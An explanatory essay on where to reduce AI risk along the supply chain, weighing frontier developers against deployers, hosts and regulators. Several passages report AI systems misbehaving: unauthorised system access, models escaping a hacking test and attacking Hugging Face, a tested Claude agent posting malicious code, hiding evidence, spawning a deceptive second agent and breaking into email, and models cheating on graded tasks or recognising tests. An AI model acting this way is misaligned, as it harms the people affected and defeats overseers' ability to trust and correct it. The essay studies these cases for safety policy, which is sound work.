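# Where to intervene along the AI supply chain to reduce risk: training or deployment

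## The AI supply chain and what leverage over risk means

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that make, adapt, host and use artificial intelligence. It starts with chip makers and data suppliers, runs through the companies that train large general-purpose models, and ends with the firms and individuals who use products containing those models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs the other needs for its AI work. For a given model, upstream therefore means nearer to its training and downstream means nearer to its use.

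People trying to reduce AI risk disagree about where along this chain their effort does the most good. Some focus on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, because dangerous capabilities originate there. Others focus on regulators and on the companies that build with, host and use the models, because they decide how risk reaches the world, especially once anyone can download a capable model.

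*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, weighed public comments that already showed this disagreement. Some commenters wanted to hold developers accountable because developers have privileged knowledge of their models. Others pointed to the companies that deploy the models. The Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on those companies, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most for society. NTIA favoured holding both accountable.

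"Chain" is a simplification. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and arrived at about 9,700 organisations, many of them in several roles at once. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot, and some cloud companies train models too. There are also loops, as when data from users goes back upstream to improve the next model. (The search started from 36 large model providers and could not pick up private deals, so the map is densest around those providers.)

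### One model, from training to use

To build a model, the developer and its contractors first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from this data as the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost partly explains why there are so few frontier developers. The developer decides what data the model learns from, even if it rents the chips from a cloud company, and outsiders often learn little about what the data contained.

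Post-training turns the raw model into something usable. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs people want and penalises the others. Between rounds of training, the developer tests the model for usefulness and dangerous abilities. At this point no one knows more about the model than the developer, but the developer's knowledge is still incomplete. Test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

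A developer is often the first user of its own models, and this internal use can begin before any customer has them. Developers already use their models to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its priorities include infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when internal use crosses a regulatory threshold. For now, the developer alone controls internal use, and outsiders see very little of it.

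Then comes release, and here the developer has a choice with lasting effects. It can offer a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, so that the provider can watch, limit or withdraw access. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run and change this open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. There are stages in between. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3: vetted security partners examined it first in controlled settings, wider access over the internet followed, and Z.AI published the weights last. (Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account.)

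Cloud companies also host other firms' models and sell access to them. The cloud company, rather than the developer, can then see the traffic. On Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Bedrock service, for example, AWS copies the model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts.

A developer can still set conditions when another company hosts its model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has policies for its most capable models that apply on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wants to use Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock must normally let AWS store all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them, because Anthropic requires it. AWS does not share this content with Anthropic. When customers use Anthropic's own service, Anthropic stores the data. The rules for OpenAI's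 models are looser. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models even from that. AWS can also ask a customer to explain how it uses a model, and can suspend access if the customer doesn't answer.

An integrator builds a product on someone else's model by adding tools, instructions, data or further training. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an ordinary customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a third adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the customer's own preferences shape the answers. Each party generally sees and controls only its own part.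 This is true even if the model is open-weight, because the published weights don't show what software other companies have put around them.

The deployer comes last in the chain. It is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its users, and it decides who may use the system, what the system may access and whether a person has to approve its actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "deployer" to companies that adapt a model, whereas EU law applies it to those that use the system. An AI system's actions can also affect people beyond its users, such as a bank's customers, who had no part in them.

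Knowledge is poorly distributed along the supply chain. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' failure modes but not how people will use the models. The companies that adapt models work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear about limitations found upstream. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST, cites earlier work showing that developers don't know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn. Workshop participants were still asking what information should pass up and down the chain, and when.

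### When a measure acts and who applies it

Debates about where to intervene often run two distinctions together. Training versus deployment is about when a measure acts. A training-time measure changes the model itself, while a deployment-time measure works around a finished model. Developer versus deployer is about who applies the measure. It is easy to assume that developers take care of training and deployers of deployment, but all four combinations occur:

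| | The developer applies it | A company downstream applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time measure | Removing hazardous text from the training data; teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Fine-tuning someone else's model to make it safer for a particular use |
| Deployment-time measure | Filtering requests to a hosted model; banning an account | Reviewing logs at the cloud host; limiting which files an AI agent can open |

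A developer can do much to reduce risk after training a model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Fable is widely available and has additional safeguards, particularly around cyberattacks and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Persuading Anthropic to tighten Fable's filters would therefore influence a frontier developer without changing training.

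Some measures are split between a developer and its customer. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, and many corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept. In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of misuse, and any alert goes to the customer's staff. OpenAI is testing something similar. Under its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can act on it, but its staff never see the text unless the customer chooses to share it. How much of its hosted traffic a developer sees therefore depends partly on negotiation with large customers.

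Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's options for reducing risk at deployment. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Companies that build on gpt-oss may have to recreate the safeguards that come with OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI can cut off a customer who abuses a hosted model, but it cannot stop the same person from running gpt-oss on a private machine. Tse and colleagues conclude that for open-weight models, risk reduction shifts to pretraining and to download platforms, hosts and deployers. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor and refuse customers, but those it refuses can go to another host or run the model themselves.

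Training-time measures can also change downstream. NTIA observed that a deployer that fine-tunes a model acts as a developer itself, and can reduce the dangers it inherited or make them worse.

### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as writing malware or getting help with a biological weapon. Every request to a hosted model passes through the host, which has at least a chance of noticing misuse. With a downloaded model, the harmful request may not pass through any company, in which case no integrator or deployer can stop it. But misuse can also happen through a deployer, as in cases Anthropic reports where attackers had stolen its corporate customers' credentials.

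Accidents can happen during use without anyone intending harm. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside company's service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply based on that classification, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress. This can happen without any single component being badly broken, and tests of the model alone would probably miss it. Other accidents start upstream. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything that companies build on it. A company that hosts a model can fix it for all users at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who install it.

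Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents fall well short of loss of control, but people worry about this sort of behaviour in more capable models. A serious failure could start in a deployer's systems, where an agent has broad permissions, or in the developer's internal use, where only the developer can prevent it. Publishing a model's weights may matter less for this risk than for misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though an open-weight developer co-wrote their framework, which makes it a less neutral source on this question.

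The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers systemic risks, such as job losses, which come from AI's spread through society more than from any one step in the chain.

### Leverage

Leverage is how much risk a given amount of effort removes when someone applies it at one point in the chain. It depends on four factors:

- How much of the risk passes through that point. All the risk from a developer's internal use passes through the developer. None of the misuse of a downloaded model on a private machine passes through a cloud host.
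- How much of that traffic the measure covers. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 but only flagged traffic to OpenAI's hosted models, and in both cases some customers can get an exemption.
- How well the measure works on what it covers. A filter that judges each request separately will struggle with what Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through.
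- How much would have been done anyway. What counts is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so persuading one of them to have a framework would have achieved nothing, while getting it to adopt a stricter one might have achieved a good deal.

The factors multiply, so a very low value for any one of them makes the result low. An excellent monitoring tool at a bank does nothing about a model that escapes control inside its developer's own network, because none of that risk passes through the bank. The same tool might prevent most of the accidents in the bank's own products, if the bank would not otherwise have monitored them. A frontier developer scores high on the first factor because it handles every capability of its models at some stage.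 But it may already have a large safety team, and an outsider who offers it another filter could be adding something the team would have built within months.

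## The case for working on frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for intervening at frontier developers in much the same form as it is made today. At the time, many existing and proposed AI rules covered the use of AI in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The paper's 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, thought such rules useful but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and the developer may not notice them. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable because malicious users keep looking for ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly through published weights, imitation or theft, and a regulator that supervises hospitals and power companies has no authority over a criminal gang that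 has obtained the model.

Anderljung and colleagues were warning about the next generation of models, and did not think the models of 2023 posed such severe risks yet. They proposed rules for release and the period after it as well as for development. They also acknowledged that whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. For example, a model can use the same copywriting skill to write internal memos for a company or disinformation for a propagandist. Others have since compared the options directly. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that the greatest leverage is at the companies building the most advanced AI.

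### Why developers

The argument has five premises, and some are much stronger than others.

Dangerous capabilities first appear at a few companies. Training a leading model is very expensive but running a finished one is cheap, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. The few who build it have the first chance to find a dangerous ability and act on it. There is also a technical reason to focus on these companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text. The claim that dangerous capabilities first appear at developers is weaker for abilities that emerge only when people combine a model with tools or new instructions. Anderljung and colleagues mention that users keep finding ways to get more out of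 a model than its developer expected, sometimes just by asking it to reason step by step.

A fix made by the developer reaches every product built on the model, provided it survives whatever integrators later do to the model. A bank, by contrast, can correct only its own chatbot. Developers also differ enough for this to matter. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it reached double figures for models from several other developers, including Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot. Products built on the worse models start with a greater tendency to cheat, although some of the gap could come from skill at recognising a test rather than from honesty.

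Developers have the access, staff and information to retrain their models, study the activity inside them and review the records of their training. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside these companies. It published three kinds of figures about itself: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power.

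Some risks arise before a developer releases a model. Thieves can steal the model, and the developer's own tests can go wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues noted that computer security researchers keep a flaw quiet until the affected company has a patch, and thought developers might similarly hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they could deploy them safely. But withholding weights helps only for a while, since in 2023 other developers commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years.

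The last two premises are the strongest because they concern work that no deployer can do instead. A developer's reach and expertise show only that it is well placed to act, and others may be too.

### Christiano's argument about training

Paul Christiano gives a reason to intervene in training itself. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they rate highly. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

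*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the argument that training rewards a model for scoring highly rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If cheating earns a high score more easily than honest work, training strengthens the cheating. Developers can penalise only the cheating they catch. The lecture summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Christiano fears that this conflict will escalate until a system treats the people who supervise it as obstacles to its task.

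His example comes from a safety test of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers stood in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

That one case doesn't show by itself that training was to blame. A smaller experiment isolates the mechanism better. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Harry Booth, reports that ordinary training, which rewarded success, taught the models to peek almost every time. Goodfire then trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's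 internal activity, to recognise cheating, and penalised the model during training when the probe detected it. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and nobody can test it at full size without access to a frontier model.

If Christiano is right about where the fault lies, a deployer's monitoring can catch individual acts of cheating, but only someone who trains the model can remove the tendency to cheat. However, Christiano thinks none of the available fixes can be relied on yet, so developers may not know what to change in training. This is partly why he thinks they should probably slow down now.

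Christiano said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He called any such number subjective. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His claim about training does not depend on these figures, but its urgency does.

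### What to ask of a developer

Someone who accepts the case still has to decide what to change. The main options are:

- Training data: leave out hazardous text, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to begin with.
- Training methods: reward how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, as Goodfire is trying to do.
- Testing: look for dangerous capabilities before release, bring in outside experts, and let the results determine whether and how to release. Anderljung and colleagues put this among their minimum standards.
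- Security of weights: protect the model from theft. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, partly for this purpose, according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- Rules for internal use: restrict what the developer does with its own new models. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to develop more capable ones, though safety work can start at once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.
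- Release decisions: hold a model back or restrict who gets it. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which Amodei said had probably cost it a significant part of its lead.
- Limits on capability: agree not to build models beyond a certain level until safeguards are ready.

Limits on capability are the most ambitious of these. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, and in late 2026 two of the leading developers began publicly discussing specific limits.

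### The proposal for capability limits

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers commit to limits they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

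Pachocki suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is attractive because it tracks general ability in one number, including abilities nobody has thought to test, and because it works no matter how much of the research AI does.

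Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different test texts, so their numbers are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also doesn't reflect the large gains from letting a model reason at length before answering.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made that last weakness central to his reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without changing its loss. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models,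 which uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Christiano worries about this same problem, which a poorly chosen limit could make worse. Anthropic's automated tests also support Kaplan's view, with a lower misalignment score for the much larger Fable 5.2 (2.67) than for the small Haiku 5.5 (3.19), though Kaplan cautions that models'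 growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

Kaplan wants a combination of measures instead of a single threshold on loss: benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, resident outside auditors, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He seems to object more to using loss as the measure than to the idea of limits.

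One of his disclosures shows how quickly a simple threshold can become outdated. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a test based only on that threshold would miss them. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the figure in 2023 as a possible first way of identifying frontier models, because it probably exceeded the computing used for any model at the time.

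### Objections

Outsiders may have little influence over these companies. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. According to Infobae, Christiano said three researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data but could not make their findings public.

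Outsiders can still influence frontier developers in some ways. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Christiano has a seat on the OpenAI committee that governs safety and security. Job candidates have some influence too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, though this is his own account and it flatters his company. Most of these routes depend on rare skills or an invitation from the company. Someone with neither may have little influence on developers, even if most of the risk passes through them.

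Helping developers with safety may also speed up the AI race. The best example is RLHF, which won praise in 2022 as a safety breakthrough because it curbed offensive answers. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that it also made today's public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. More generally, companies hesitate to hand important work to unreliable AI, so making it more reliable removes a reason to hold back. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models while encouraging rivals to copy its responsible practices also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks the practices are woefully inadequate anyway.

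One reply is that developers race for money and national advantage, and would do so without help from safety researchers. That may be true of their motives, but RLHF still affected how fast they could go. The concern about speeding up the race is most serious for work that improves a product, such as training a model to follow instructions. It applies much less to securing weights, delaying internal use or holding back a release, which tend to slow the developer down. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Outsiders therefore have reason to prefer measures like these, both because they are less likely to speed up the race and because developers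 are less likely to take them unprompted than to improve their products, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

Companies that don't take part are another problem. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that common limits would require Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to accept the same measurements as OpenAI and Anthropic while competing fiercely. Pachocki's proposal also did not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

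Restraint by the leaders might slow others even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers, which it puts six or seven months behind, to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers learn from the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But a follower can copy a leader's capabilities without its safeguards, and if it then publishes the weights, the leader's caution will only have delayed the spread of those capabilities.

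## The case for working on deployers, integrators and regulators

If rivals will copy a frontier model's abilities and publish the weights anyway, caution at the leading companies only delays the risk. Many people conclude that most of the effort should go to the companies that build AI into products or use it in their operations, and to the regulators who can give those companies orders.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers already assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier model safety usually look beyond any particular use and ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

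The case for working downstream makes four claims, and it is possible to accept some without the others:

- Whether an output does harm depends on context that the developer can't see.
- Most use of AI happens outside the companies that develop it.
- Every extra service between a model and the world is a place to check.
- Measures at the point of use still work when the model is open-weight or foreign.

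### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the first claim in their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the model never receives the malicious attachment. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

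They make much the same argument about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Training a model to resist jailbreaks doesn't help in these cases, because the attacker never asks for anything the model would refuse.

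One answer is to give the model more context. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model with access to a user's personal information could better judge that user's intentions. But giving it that access breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and gives thieves more personal data to steal.

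This argument is stronger against training-time measures than against working with developers. A single request reveals little, but whoever hosts a model can review everything an account has asked. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is much easier than building safety into the model. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The host is often the developer, so the argument supports helping OpenAI detect abusive accounts as well as helping a bank supervise its chatbot.

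It also matters how many legitimate users would lose out if a model refused. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally made another for intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it because a model can't tell whether someone consented, so a developer can only block all intimate images. They still think this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd.

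That correction weakens their general rule. If a blanket refusal is sometimes justified despite the good uses it blocks, the missing context doesn't settle the matter, and the harms and benefits of each capability have to be compared separately. Very few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with making a virus more transmissible, and a developer could vet them individually. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* similarly argues that limits on capabilities and access almost always hinder some good uses but are increasingly warranted for certain high-risk systems. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, and it means that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for phishing but much weaker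 for the most dangerous biology.

### Most use happens elsewhere

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make the second and third claims in a 2026 essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. They say most AI deployment happens outside the frontier developers, in businesses, government systems and consumer products. They give no figure, but the claim is hard to dispute.

However, a large share of use may not carry a large share of risk, because most use is harmless and one successful biological attack could outweigh a great many chatbot errors. The claim matters most for accidents, which often become visible only in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether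 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. A hospital could have discovered the problem by comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to its patients, without knowing anything about how the tool worked.

### The payment analogy

Mawby and Landes compare AI to card payments to show why extra services are useful places to check. When a customer taps a card in a shop, the till sends the details to a payment processor, which forwards them to the card network. The bank that issued the card authorises the payment, and clearing and settlement systems then move the money. In a sense all card fraud happens at a bank, since a bank has to release the money, but fraud may be easier to prevent at another step, so it would be a mistake to leave prevention to banks alone.

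Similarly, a request to an AI product may pass through the product's own guardrails, software that chooses a model, and monitoring tools before it meets the developer's safeguards. An AI agent's actions may pass through several more services before they have any effect. Mawby and Landes consider work on frontier developers necessary, but inefficient as the only approach. (Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes started a programme for people who want to found one, so both have an interest in there being room for such companies.)

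The extra checks add less protection if they miss the same things. Suppose three services each catch 70% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 2.7% of the requests get through all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three use the same filter, 30% get through, the same as with one service.

A more serious problem with the analogy is that open-weight models have no equivalent of the issuing bank, which every card payment must pass through and which can refuse a payment even if every other check fails. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it privately. Doing so also avoids the guardrails and monitoring tools, so most of the layers that Mawby and Landes want to strengthen no longer apply. The only checks left are with the outside suppliers an attacker needs, such as an email provider to deliver the messages or a company to supply synthetic DNA.

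Banks also get better feedback than companies that host AI models. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar payment will usually report it, so the bank learns what fraud looks like. A company hosting a model seldom finds out what someone did with an answer.

The analogy therefore works well for accidents in commercial products and misuse of hosted models, but badly for misuse of models run on private machines, which is what most worries people about open weights.

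### Open-weight and foreign models

The fourth claim covers two different situations. In one, a bank runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The bank can restrict which files the model can open and require a person to approve payments, and its regulator can insist on both. Neither the bank nor the regulator needs influence over the developer to do this.

When a criminal runs a model at home, there is no deployer to work with. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* argues that guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models, so managing this risk means focusing on the effects of misuse.

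This is mostly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by downstream defences. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, if any, so they keep working as open-weight models spread. But email providers and DNA suppliers run them, not the companies that deploy AI. Their success is no reason to think that monitoring a bank's chatbot would stop private misuse.

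Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open weights. Their latest full statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones at most, so governments that relied on restricting access would have to keep adding restrictions.

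Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is also sceptical of nonproliferation. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that individual restrictions may have a place in a broader strategy, but considers it a mistake to think mainly in terms of nonproliferation over periods longer than a couple of years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded with better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws, and did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They also admit that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI.

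They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to act together. This is a large practical weakness, because thousands of hospitals, for example, would each have to fix their own systems. Resilience may cover risks that no developer can address, but a given amount of effort might not produce much of it.

### Does the danger wait for deployment?

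These recommendations rest on Narayanan and Kapoor's broader theory of a long chain from invention to impact, in which researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." On this view, each stage gives people another chance to intervene.

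They apply this even to AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. They expect that a system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, for example, would not be given more responsibility. They think some systems will behave deceptively, but treat this as an engineering problem.

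The best reply to this case is that some dangers arise before any deployment. No customer had deployed the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) adds that AI systems doing research inside AI companies have insider-level access to the companies' most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised one of these systems could subtly influence future ones. Deployers' rules, such as a hospital's procurement rules, can't prevent that. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the July attack, though, so the attack also gives some support to defending potential targets.

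Extending trust gradually also depends on a system behaving the same way once it has more power. Models are getting better at recognising tests, so their good behaviour on small tasks is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about whether their thesis would hold if AI began to improve itself. In 2025 they said it would, although a footnote conceded that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, although no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Self-improvement is therefore closer than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote.

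Narayanan and Kapoor's policies could be right even if their theory is wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, but it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. They think regulators are right to emphasise use over development, but they also want transparency requirements for developers.

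### "Regulate use, not development"

People who mainly want less regulation make a similar argument, often summed up as "regulate use, not development". In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) phrases it as "Police the API, Not the Model". An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model.

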